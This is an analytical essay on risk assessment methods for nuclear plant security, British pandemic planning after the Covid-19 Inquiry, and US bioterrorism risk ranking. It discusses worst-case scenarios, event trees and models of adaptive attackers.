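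The different settings explain some of the difference in advice. Power plants have detailed models of how equipment failures lead to a release, and analysts can reuse them by assuming that attackers caused the failures. Those models are less useful to someone guarding bomb material, who mainly needs to know what thieves might try. The committees also disagreed about how much uncertainty makes an estimate useless, a dispute that recurs in American work on bioterrorism. Kirkham and Kuperman quote one scholar who put the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a nuclear weapon at well below one in a million, and another who put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on American soil within a decade at 50%. The estimates are for different events, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

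The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) covers more than the security of particular sites. It sorts the threats of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism into classes of scenarios instead of defining a single attacker. This can help analysts notice dangers that a profile of one attacker leaves out, but a guard force can't train to defeat a class of scenarios. The report's history of nuclear war analysis also shows that probabilities were easier to apply to equipment than to decisions. Weapon designers could work to a one-in-a-million limit on the chance that an accidental detonation of a warhead's explosives would produce a significant nuclear yield. But analysts relied increasingly on war games to judge whether a crisis would escalate.

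### The rules in force and the 2026 proposal

The American rules are still based on the attacker profile. The commission imposed the 2003 revision through orders, and NRC's *Design Basis Threat* rule of 2007 then put similar requirements into the general regulations. Since March 2026, developers of new reactors have also had an optional licensing route called Part 53. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026), a law firm's commentary, describes probabilistic risk assessment as central to security planning under Part 53. The section of the regulations containing the design basis threats also covers these reactors, so the two methods now coexist.

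In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security rules. The revision was still a proposal in September. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release from the NRC (2026) that the existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would keep the design basis threat for power reactors but change what operators have to prevent. Operators must now prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent a release of radiation above set dose limits.

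That change could greatly alter a plant's defences even though the attackers in the profile stay the same. If an operator could show that those attackers were incapable of causing such a release, even with no guards or staff responding, the plant would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule. This exemption is most likely to help new designs with built-in safety features. For other plants, the NRC would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each operator work out how many it needs. Operators could also rely on the police alone, with the commission's prior approval. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

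In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman objected that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that cause severe damage and release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC answers that existing reactors would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage, but operators would be free to look for cheaper ways to comply.

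Some spent fuel stores could stop using the design basis threat. The NRC argues that the potential consequences are much lower where there is no fuelled reactor and all the spent fuel is in robust containers. It bases this judgement on potential harm, without using a probability of attack. The 2016 committee wanted to try a full risk assessment on this kind of facility.

NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the commission voted in April to run security inspections with about half the previous resources. Operators will do more to develop the mock attacks, subject to the NRC's approval. Lyman describes a bigger change, in which operators will run the exercises by 2028 while the NRC observes. On either account, operators will know more about the test in advance. GAO saw a milder form of this problem in 2006, when a lapse in protecting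 the plan for one mock attack may have helped a plant's guards perform better.

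## Britain's pandemic planning and the reasonable worst case

The British plans dealt with naturally occurring disease. They are still relevant to security planning because the government ranks pandemics in the same National Security Risk Assessment as terrorist attacks and armed conflict, and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each. A public inquiry has also documented what happened when officials prepared for a pandemic around one such scenario. Their task was easier in one respect than that of a nuclear regulator, who has to plan for attackers who can study the defences and choose another route.

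The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel officials to hand over documents and testify, first examined the country's preparations. Its chair, Hallett (2024), drew on more than 18,000 relevant documents and the testimony of 68 witnesses, and concluded in *Module 1 report* that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### How officials chose the scenarios

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that then coordinated emergency planning, compiled the assessment, but it asked the department responsible for each risk to write the scenario. Under the method guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, departments were to base each scenario on intelligence reports, data and historical precedent. The scenario had to represent the consequences of its group of risks well and be likely enough to include. In 2014 and 2016 officials dropped anything with less than a 1 in 20,000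 chance over the next five years, which is about the same as the 2019 threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year.

The health department used two scenarios to cover all human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new disease other than influenza, which the department assumed would cause a small outbreak.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
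|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 officials reached the influenza figure of 820,000 deaths by assuming that half the population, or 32.8 million people, would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die.

A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It gave a figure of 750,000 deaths for a reasonable worst case. Multiplying the two to get an expected loss of 22,500 deaths a year would be a mistake, because the 3% is the frequency of all influenza pandemics, while the 750,000 deaths belong to an especially bad one. The swine flu pandemic of 2009, for example, was fairly mild for most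 people who caught it. A proper estimate of expected loss would need several levels of severity, each with its own probability.

Officials knew that the worst case was uncertain. The summary sheet for pandemic influenza in the 2016 assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), has a chart whose key lists an upper and a lower range as well as the worst case. But Hallett found very little planning for more than one scenario in either 2016 or 2019.

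The emerging disease scenario had a weaker basis. The health department modelled it solely on the 2002 and 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease. It did so even though the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that an outbreak of this kind was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. Hallett called the use of a single model a significant error, because it implied that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

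The two death tolls were also based on different assumptions about the response. In the influenza scenario, officials estimated 820,000 deaths without accounting for countermeasures, because their effect would depend on the virus. In the emerging disease scenario, the estimate of 200 deaths assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Writing a worst case for every risk was supposed to make risks comparable, but a minister comparing these figures couldn't tell how much of the 4,100-fold difference came from the diseases and how much from the assumed response. Hallett recommended that future assessments explain such assumptions clearly and consistently.

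### The safeguards that nobody planned

When Covid-19 arrived, Britain's only strategy for a pandemic was the influenza strategy of 2011. According to the strategy, it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either in the country where it emerged or on its arrival in Britain. The aim was to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. A country could meet this standard without preventing most of those deaths.

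Two broad approaches can reduce such a toll before a vaccine or effective treatment exists. Mitigation slows an epidemic and lowers its peak to relieve hospitals, though a similar number of people may eventually catch the disease. Suppression cuts transmission enough that infections fall. The 2011 strategy described the effectiveness of mitigation as "not certain" and didn't mention suppression.

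Britain had testing, contact tracing and isolation for small outbreaks of very dangerous diseases, but no system that it could expand for a pandemic. It also had no plans for large-scale border screening or quarantine. According to successive risk assessments from 2008 to 2019, the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but never received one. The only plans it received that were specific to SARS or to MERS, a related disease, were interim documents that two health agencies wrote in 2003 and 2014. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

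Officials had not worked out when a lockdown might be justified either. The 2011 strategy relied on people following advice voluntarily, with legal compulsion as a last resort, and the Treasury had no plan for supporting the economy if people had to stay at home for months. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that the government devised lockdown during the pandemic, with no guidelines for when to use it. In 2022 a government board observed that lockdown accounted for part of a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, but the risk assessments still contained no full analysis of the harm such measures could do.

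The government had already received advice on several of these measures. After the first British SARS case in 2003, an exercise called Shipshape drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine and border health security. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation at home had controlled SARS in countries with large outbreaks, even without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. Britain would have needed many more staff to do the same, and a planning scenario with 2,000 casualties gave departments little reason to pay for them. The experience of SARS was a good reason to work out what these measures would require, though it doesn't prove that they would have stopped Covid-19, since their effect depends on the disease.

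Hancock and John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, disagreed about how much the single scenario was to blame for this. Hancock told the Inquiry that choosing influenza over a coronavirus mattered less than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a pandemic's effects without trying to prevent them. He had been responsible for the strategy for about eighteen months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. Edmunds traced the same failure to the influenza scenario, which largely left out any attempt to reduce the deaths.

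These were two separate mistakes, and correcting one might not have corrected the other. Planning around one scenario didn't oblige anyone to treat its deaths as inevitable, since a forecast of 820,000 influenza deaths is a strong reason to look for ways of preventing them. A second scenario would have helped little if officials had only counted its deaths in the same way. It would have helped if they had asked what it would take to control a disease like SARS that spread as widely as influenza, because that question leads directly to mass testing and tracing.

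The 2011 strategy stated that plans should suit a wide range of scenarios and that officials could adapt them to an outbreak such as SARS. But nobody had checked whether they could, and the statement alone did not train contact tracers or build laboratories. In 2020 the government abandoned the strategy almost at once.

The Inquiry's evidence about what the plans left out is stronger than its evidence about what better plans would have achieved. Hallett wrote only that better preparation might have avoided some of the financial cost and human harm. She also judged the plans knowing which disease had come. Experts across the Western world had considered influenza the greatest pandemic danger, and she agreed that it was and still is. Several witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

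Hallett rejected that defence, and the record supports her. The World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS, both recent coronavirus outbreaks, as research priorities in 2017. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that might cause the next pandemic. Planners could have added a scenario for a pandemic of a new disease without predicting Covid-19.

### Early warnings and the secretariat's defence

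Deirdre Hine reviewed the British response to swine flu in 2010 and was concerned that people could mistake reasonable worst-case scenarios for predictions, when each is only one of the scenarios they might plan against. Officials had always said that the scenarios were not predictions, but if a plan contains only one scenario, the people who use it may treat it as a forecast anyway.

In 2013, Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister, David Cameron, that departments used the national assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but less consistently to decide how to prevent them. He made the same point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound like "a broken record". Hine and Walport gave their warnings long before Covid-19, so they were not speaking with hindsight.

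In January 2021, a year into the pandemic, the secretariat commissioned its first external review of the method, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. The academy advised officials to generate a range of scenarios for every risk, to explore uncertainty and identify additional planning needs. It also advised them not to let likelihood be the main influence on priorities. The academy intended 12 of its recommendations for immediate use and also offered a more radical "blank page" alternative to the existing method.

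Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach. She said officials could not reasonably be expected to anticipate and plan for everything. Their system was to use good risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, and then adapt them quickly to events. She said planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

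This is a reasonable objection to writing several scenarios for every risk. Three for each of the 87 standalone risks on today's public register would make 261, and departments would have to write, score and update them all. The objection is less convincing for pandemics. The government's assessments had consistently ranked pandemic influenza first among civil emergencies since 2005, so any extra effort was best spent there. One more pandemic scenario would have filled the most obvious gap without adding work on the other risks.

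Hallett wanted planners to start with a range of disease characteristics, work out how severe the results might be, and then set out possible responses with their likely benefits and side effects, rather than just add one more scenario. She suggested considering diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% or more of those who fall ill. If half of a population of 67 million fell ill, 0.01% would mean 3,350 deaths and 10% would mean 3.35 million. Ministers would find it hard to avoid closing every school at the upper end, but could hardly justify it at the lower end, so they can't judge what response would be proportionate from a plan for 2.5% alone.

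### More scenarios with less weight on likelihood

The Inquiry's third recommendation calls for the British governments to move away from relying on single reasonable worst cases. They would instead assess a wider range of scenarios and consider prevention as well as consequences. They would also examine combinations of risks, long-term risks, the effects on vulnerable people and the country's ability to respond.

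Hallett asked for a longer list of scenarios, without the probabilities that would make it a weighted set of pathways. She agreed with the academy that likelihood should count for less, and worried that the government might again choose its scenarios mainly on that basis. She therefore supported one main feature of a weighted set, its multiple scenarios, but was sceptical of the other, its use of probabilities.

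Two arguments led her to this view. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, argued that unlikely events with huge impacts still have huge impacts if they happen. That is a good argument against ranking risks by likelihood alone, but not against ranking them by expected loss, which gave the rarest pathway in the opening example the largest share.

The academy's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use probabilities. The academy said officials would find it hard to assess likelihood with much confidence across all risks. Even the 3% estimate for pandemic influenza, one of the better documented risks, came from only three events, and the expert committee had declined to give a number for a new disease. If the probabilities are mostly guesswork, multiplying by them may produce a worse ranking than looking at harm and preparedness alone.

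Still, officials need some idea of likelihood to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and Hallett relied on it herself when she called a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* also ask governments to publish regular cost-benefit analyses of accepting risks compared with acting to reduce them. Those analyses require at least a rough probability.

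The cost of Covid-19 illustrates how much the probability matters. Hallett cites an estimate that the pandemic will cost the government more than £376 billion. Suppose that a permanent testing and tracing system would save a tenth of that sum, or £37.6 billion, in a similar pandemic. If the chance of such a pandemic is 1% a year, the system is worth up to £376 million a year in savings alone, before counting lives saved. If the chance is 3%, it is worth up to £1.13 billion. Officials who thought the true probability lay between the two could justify spending £300 million a year without a better estimate, but they would need one to justify £1 billion.

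Likelihood matters much less once a pandemic has begun. Ministers choosing between closing schools and expanding testing need to know how the disease spreads, whom it harms and what each measure would cost. Most of the planning that Hallett found missing concerned such questions. The National Academies' committee on nuclear plants reasoned the same way when it recommended assuming that an attack had started and comparing defences from that point.

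### The government's reply and what followed

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) agreed that it should not base assessment and planning on a single reasonable worst case alone. It pointed out that Cabinet Office guidance already required departments to generate several varied scenarios, and that the national assessment listed versions of a risk separately if they might need significantly different plans. It promised to make these variations more prominent and state the assumptions behind each assessment more clearly.

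The government kept the worst case, however. It considers a plausible but challenging scenario the right benchmark for developing generic capabilities, which responders can use in many kinds of emergency. A worst case helps planners decide how many hospital beds or emergency staff the country might need, but it is less useful for deciding whether to buy tests or ventilators, because that choice depends on the disease.

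By 2026, the government also promised to pilot the academy's alternative, which considers how prepared the country is for each risk instead of how likely the risk is. This approach follows the part of the Inquiry's advice that differs most from using a weighted set. It could reveal a missing capability that nobody would notice in a table of probabilities and deaths, but a list of gaps doesn't show which ones are worth the cost of filling.

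Officials had rewritten the pandemic scenario before Hallett reported. In the 2022 assessment, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they replaced influenza with a more generic pandemic and raised the likelihood of both disease risks. In the Cabinet Office's later scenario, a respiratory pandemic kills 2.5% of those who fall ill, sends 4% to hospital and causes an emergency lasting at least nine months. The UK Government's March 2026 pandemic strategy gives the resulting totals as 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 deaths, with half the population ill.

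Officials have removed influenza from the scenario but kept the main figures from 2019, which are the share of people who fall ill and the share of the ill who die. The scenario still leaves out countermeasures. Leaving them out can help planners see how much harm countermeasures need to prevent, but it becomes a problem if they treat 840,000 deaths as the outcome they have to manage, as they did with the old figure.

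The detailed assessments below the national one have become more varied. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) contains a separate worst case for each health hazard, and Pulse Today reports that one of them is a global pandemic of a novel coronavirus that overwhelms health services. According to the government's reply, the assessment also explores scenarios in which countermeasures reduce the harm. This is close to what Hallett wanted, although every worst case still receives a score from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact.

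In a July 2025 progress report, the UK Government (2025) announced that work with the academy had begun on the preparedness pilot, which would compare the country's capabilities with a broader range of scenarios. That autumn the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and used the initial findings in its 2026 strategy. Pandemic planning now covers five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, by contact, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes.

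The national method has changed more slowly. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), an implementation report from July, confirms that the assessment and its public version still set out one reasonable worst case for each risk. Officials are reviewing the method and considering multiple scenarios, but any changes will take effect only from 2027, more than five years after the academy's advice. Meanwhile, the government has tested 23 response capabilities against the existing worst cases, and for the first time it had a dedicated team to challenge the results.

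## Bioterrorism risk assessment in the United States

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the American government had to decide which biological agents (germs and toxins that an attacker might use as weapons) to prepare for. In 2004 Congress and the White House each gave part of this work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). To show Congress which medicines the country needed, DHS described one severe attack with each agent. To give the White House a guide to overall biodefence spending, it built a computer model that assigned probabilities to a huge number of attacks and used them to rank 28 agents. DHS was therefore using both planning scenarios and a weighted set of pathways to assess the same danger in the same years.

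### One severe attack for each agent

DHS developed the material threat assessment in response to the Project BioShield Act. According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011), DHS first asks intelligence officials to describe a plausible attack that terrorists might choose to cause as many casualties as possible. Analysts then estimate how many people the attack would expose, and to what doses. DHS uses these estimates to decide whether the agent is a "material threat", meaning one serious enough to affect national security. By 2011 it had assessed 17 agents or classes of agent, some of them chemical or radioactive, and had declared 14 material threats.

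The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then feeds the exposure numbers into its own models to estimate how many people would fall ill or die, and how those totals would change if officials detected the attack late or handed out medicine slowly. Working groups from several departments use the results to decide what types of medicine the country needs and how much of each. By 2011, HHS had issued 19 reports on this modelling. Four were about anthrax and covered topics such as the cost of treatments and different ways of using the vaccine.

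Planners don't consider how likely the attack is when they calculate how many courses of treatment are needed. If a scenario exposes 200,000 people and each needs one course, planners start from 200,000 courses, whether the annual chance of the attack is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. HHS objected when GAO called the material threat assessments "risk assessments", because they give no probability that anyone will use the agent. GAO kept the term but said it was using the term loosely.

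Leaving out the probability does little harm when planners only want to know how much medicine an attack would require. It matters more if there isn't enough money to prepare for all 14 agents. An agent that only an exceptional group could use gets the same label as one that less capable groups could use, as long as both scenarios are plausible, so the labels don't show which medicine to buy first.

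The scenario largely determines how much medicine HHS buys, so the departments had reason to care who wrote it. GAO found that DHS had no written procedure and had consulted other departments in at least four ways over the 17 assessments. DHS usually discussed the scenario with HHS beforehand, but in one case it held neither a preliminary discussion nor a workshop. In 2008 HHS declined to sign a draft agreement with DHS, partly because it was concerned about its own role in choosing the assumptions and data. Both departments signed a joint plan for the assessments in late 2012, according to an update from GAO. GAO was checking how well the departments worked together, so its review is not evidence of whether the exposure estimates were right.

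### Ranking 28 agents with an event tree

The White House wanted a new assessment every two years to help it set priorities for research, planning and preparedness. DHS completed the first, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, in January 2006, according to the National Research Council, and issued the full report that October.

The DHS assessment used an event tree that began before any attack was under way, unlike the one the National Academies recommended for nuclear plants. Its first stage covered how often a terrorist group would start an attack. A later stage covered the choice of agent, and the sixteenth covered whether the same group might attack again. Each complete route through the tree was one misuse pathway. Separate models estimated how many people the attack on each pathway would harm.

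The probabilities came from expert elicitation, with intelligence analysts judging what terrorists were likely to do. An expert who gave a probability for a late stage had to take everything at the earlier stages as given. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the council's later review, points out that DHS collected these probabilities in the tree's chronological order, which analysts seldom do. The experts gave a range for each probability. The computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied the probabilities along each pathway together, then by the harm. Adding up the results for all of an agent's pathways gave its expected loss.

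The calculation for two invented agents, with most of the stages merged, might look like this.

| Agent | Chance that attackers choose it | Chance that the attack succeeds | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths per attempted attack | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 800 | 82% |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 980 | 100% |

Someone who compared only the severe scenarios, with 3,000 deaths from Y and 2,000 from X, might buy medicine for Y first. X ranks well above Y in the event tree because attackers are more likely to choose X and more likely to succeed with it.

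The last column shows the kind of result DHS reported. The National Academies explain that DHS divided each agent's figure by the total for all agents, so that the average results added up to 1. DHS then sorted the agents into priority groups because it considered the estimates too uncertain to support a strict ranking.

DHS also ranked the agents by a simpler method, which combined their scores on several criteria. In its response to the council's review, DHS (2008) said this method confirmed 75% to 80% of the event tree's ranking. The agreement suggests that most of the ranking didn't depend on the details of the tree, though two methods can also agree because they share assumptions about terrorists.

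### The National Research Council's verdict

DHS asked the National Research Council in 2006 to review the assessment. The council's interim report was fairly favourable, and DHS quoted its description of the method as "adequate but incomplete". In its final report, published in September 2008, the council advised against using the assessment for any decisions until DHS had corrected the faults in it. DHS had seen a draft that January, during a security check, and wrote a long rebuttal. The 2006 assessment was classified, and DHS pointed out that even the council's peer reviewers couldn't read it. Outsiders therefore can't settle many of the disagreements about what the model did.

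The committee objected to how DHS had used probability theory, not to the theory itself. DHS had asked about newer ways of handling great uncertainty, such as fuzzy logic, and the committee replied that probability theory was suited to the task.

One objection was that DHS reported only each agent's share of the total risk. Suppose the government buys medicine for agent X that cuts the expected deaths from each attempted attack with it from 1,000 to 100. If attackers choose X as often as before, X's contribution to total expected deaths falls from 800 to 80, and the total falls from 980 to 260. Agent Y's share rises from 18% to 69%, although Y is no more dangerous than before. A reader who sees only the shares can't tell that the country has become safer, or whether the total was ever large enough to justify the spending. DHS answered that its customers in the White House had asked for relative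 risk and that anyone could easily undo the division, but in that case DHS could have reported both sets of figures.

The committee also reported mathematical errors that had corrupted the results. DHS could identify only one real mistake among them, in a formula for the expected number of attacks. It said that the mistake changed the absolute risk by a factor of two, not ten as the committee claimed, and didn't affect the shares at all. This is a fair defence of the ranking, since a factor that multiplies every agent's risk equally cancels out, but it works only because DHS reported only shares. The committee's more basic objection to this part of the model was that so much would change after a first attack that none of the old probabilities would still apply. It advised DHS to drop both the first and the sixteenth stages.

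An appendix from the National Academies argued that the experts' ranges could contradict each other. If a stage has two outcomes and the first has a probability of A, the second must have a probability of 1 − A, so experts can't give each outcome a separate range. DHS replied that it had avoided this problem by turning every stage with several outcomes into a series of two-way splits. For three outcomes, the computer would draw a probability *a* for the first, then a probability *b* for the second if the first had not happened. The three probabilities are then *a*, (1 − *a*)*b* and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which always add up to 1. If DHS described its model accurately, its argument was the stronger one.

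The dispute over whether to use ranges is harder to settle. The committee said that DHS could replace each range with its average and get the same results with far less work. Suppose an expert thinks the probability at each of two stages is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Each average is 0.2, and their product is 0.04. The committee is right if the expert's errors at the two stages are independent, because the average of the possible products is then also 0.04. But an expert who underestimates terrorists at one stage may well do so at the other. If the probabilities are equally likely to be both 0.1 or both 0.3, the average product is (0.01 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.05. With ten stages that are either all 0.1 or all 0.3, the average product would be about 29 times as large as the product of the ten averages.

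DHS gave a different reason for keeping the ranges, to show decision-makers how uncertain the ranking was. That is a good reason, but the 2006 model drew its values independently, so its ranges would not have captured shared errors like these.

The committee thought that the disease model, which moves people between groups such as the infected and the recovered, was too detailed for the data available on any of the agents. DHS said that it had used this kind of model for only the six contagious agents in 2006, and that the committee had reviewed a proposal for the 2008 assessment. If DHS is right, the criticism was useful advice for the 2008 assessment but not a good reason to discard the 2006 one.

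### Attackers who respond to safeguards

The council's most important objection was that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as random events. DHS had asked experts at the start to estimate the probability that attackers would choose a particular course, but the council thought the analysis should produce that probability.

The invented agents show why this matters. The medicine for X cuts expected deaths from 980 per attempted attack to 260, but only if attackers still choose X 80% of the time. If they all learn about the medicine and switch to Y, the figure is 900, which is barely an improvement. Suppose that the government could have spent the same money on a more general safeguard, such as faster diagnosis of unusual diseases, that would cut expected deaths to 400 whichever agent the attackers chose. With fixed probabilities, the medicine looks better, at 260 against 400. The two options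 are equal when 37.5% of attackers choose Y:

0.625 × 100 + 0.375 × 900 = 400

If displacement raises Y's share from 20% to anything above 37.5%, the general safeguard is the better purchase.

DHS rejected the claim that it had ignored intelligent attackers. It said that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions, and considered the likely consequences of an attack, before giving their probabilities. According to DHS, one committee member, Stephen Pollock, agreed at a meeting that analysts could do this. But even an excellent estimate of what terrorists would do under today's safeguards doesn't show what they would do after the government buys new ones. DHS would need a separate estimate for each purchase it was considering. This feedback between attackers' and defenders' choices is one reason the National Research Council rejected simple multiplication in its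 2010 review.

Gerald Brown, a member of the 2008 committee, and Louis Anthony Cox took the argument further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In one of their hypothetical examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers learn of the ranking. They choose the middle attack because the defenders may be ready for the top two and the bottom two look too difficult. The two attacks ranked highest then have no chance of happening. If the attackers instead chose whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, any ranking would come true, even a random one.

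Secrecy partly addresses the problem in these two examples, and DHS did keep its ranking classified. But the threats a government prepares for are harder to hide. GAO's public report, for instance, listed the agents that DHS had declared material threats. Brown and Cox also showed that a fixed probability can mislead even if attackers never see the analysis.

In one example, a group can attack one of two ports. Everyone initially believes that an attack would have a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one port, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two, which would cut them to 200,000 at either. An analyst who assumes that the attackers will choose the port with the better odds will predict an attack on B and spend the whole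 budget there, but the attackers may be able to find out more before they choose.

| What the attackers can find out first | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender protects both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the middle row, the attackers have a 60% chance of learning that an attack on B would work, in which case they attack B. Otherwise they turn to A, where they have a 30% chance of success. Brown and Cox calculated that protecting both ports would save an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for protecting only B. In the bottom row, the attackers prefer A if both attacks would work, and a defender who protects only B does much worse. The experts' original probabilities of success are correct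 in all three rows.

Records of past attacks can be misleading for a similar reason. Brown and Cox imagined a defender who knows how often each of two methods has succeeded but not who used them.

| Attackers | Successes with method 1 | Successes with method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

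The defender sees only the totals in the bottom row and strengthens the defences against method 1, expecting that attackers who switch to method 2 will usually fail. But both kinds of attacker have succeeded about twice as often with method 2. Its overall success rate looks low because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers used method 1 so often if they knew that method 2 was better. Perhaps good opportunities for method 2 were rare, in which case fewer attackers would switch to it successfully.

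These examples show what could go wrong, but not how often terrorists switch between methods. Brown and Cox were also too sweeping about expert judgement. They cited research by the political scientist Philip Tetlock to claim that experts' probabilities for political and military decisions tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. The Canadian intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored were far better than that, though the scores left out the conditional forecasts that a defender would need to predict displacement.

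### Putting attackers' decisions into the model

The committee proposed three ways to model an attacker who reacts to safeguards. The first was a decision model by its chair, Gregory Parnell. The second had three levels: the government chooses its safeguards, the attackers see them and choose an attack, and the government responds with whatever it has bought. The third was a game theory model that also allowed for chance in the outcome. Models of this kind calculate which attack would suit the attackers best once the safeguards are in place, rather than giving their choice a fixed probability.

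To apply a three-level model to the invented agents, an analyst would work backwards from how the attackers would respond to each government choice. If the government does nothing, the attackers choose X and expected deaths are 1,000. If it buys medicine for X, they choose Y and expected deaths are 900. If it buys the general safeguard, expected deaths are 400 whichever agent they choose, so the government should buy the safeguard.

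DHS thought that the council's decision model amounted to planning for the worst case, because it assumed that attackers would choose whichever attack did the most damage. DHS doubted that terrorists could identify that attack, since a biological attack involves many complicated steps and even the government's own models couldn't always predict the consequences. DHS argued that the model should turn on the damage terrorists *believe* an attack would do, and nobody had data on that. This is a strong objection to using such a model to forecast what terrorists will do, but it is odd coming from DHS, whose own material threat assessments started from attacks by terrorists who wanted as many casualties as possible.

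DHS and the committee disagreed less than their language suggested. The committee asked DHS to explore these models in addition to event trees, and DHS said it had already budgeted for work on decision models. DHS also commissioned Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to review the literature and poll specialists on whether event trees were suitable for terrorism. DHS's list of specialists includes John Garrick, who had helped define risk as a set of scenarios, probabilities and consequences. The specialists' replies convinced DHS that the question was at least debatable and that no single model could solve every problem. DHS admitted the exercise was not a full and formal study.

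Ezell, von Winterfeldt and colleagues developed this reply in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, the 2010 article that Brown and Cox were answering. They defended expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and treated event trees as one tool to use alongside decision trees and game models. People on both sides were defending their own work, since their co-author Steve Bennett had managed the DHS assessment and Parnell had designed one of the committee's alternatives.

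A combined model can keep probabilities for matters of chance, such as whether equipment works or a doctor recognises the disease, and calculate the attackers' choice separately. It can also allow for attackers who are poorly informed. Suppose that a share *w* of attackers always choose the agent that would now kill more people, while the rest still choose X 80% of the time. After the government buys medicine for X, the share who choose Y is:

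*w* + 0.2 × (1 − *w*)

This exceeds 37.5% when *w* is above about 22%. Officials choosing between the medicine and the general safeguard therefore only need to judge whether more than about a fifth of attackers would notice the medicine and switch. Intelligence analysts may know something about that, and a rough estimate may be enough.

If officials know nothing about what the attackers can find out, Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, which keeps the greatest expected loss as low as possible across all the probabilities that fit the evidence. For the two ports, that means protecting both, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000, compared with 342,000 for protecting only B. If the attackers turn out to have no way of finding anything out, however, protecting both results in 60,000 more expected deaths. Someone must also decide which possibilities to include, and if officials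 include every attack they can imagine, they are planning for the worst case again.

### Later changes and what the assessments influenced

After the final review, DHS promised to adopt every "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendation in later assessments. In the 2008 edition, it had already corrected the formula for multiple attacks and added indirect economic losses and effects on farming and the environment. It kept reporting relative risk, against the wishes of Pollock's committee, but used an improved calculation that Pollock had helped develop.

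DHS also began involving other departments earlier in the process. In 2006 it asked HHS for comments only after drafting the assessment. By 2011 it had regular working groups of specialists from across the government, and another group from the intelligence agencies to review its threat information. The committee had advised against extending the method to chemical and radioactive weapons, but DHS had issued two chemical assessments and two that combined the different kinds of weapon, and was planning one for radiological and nuclear attacks.

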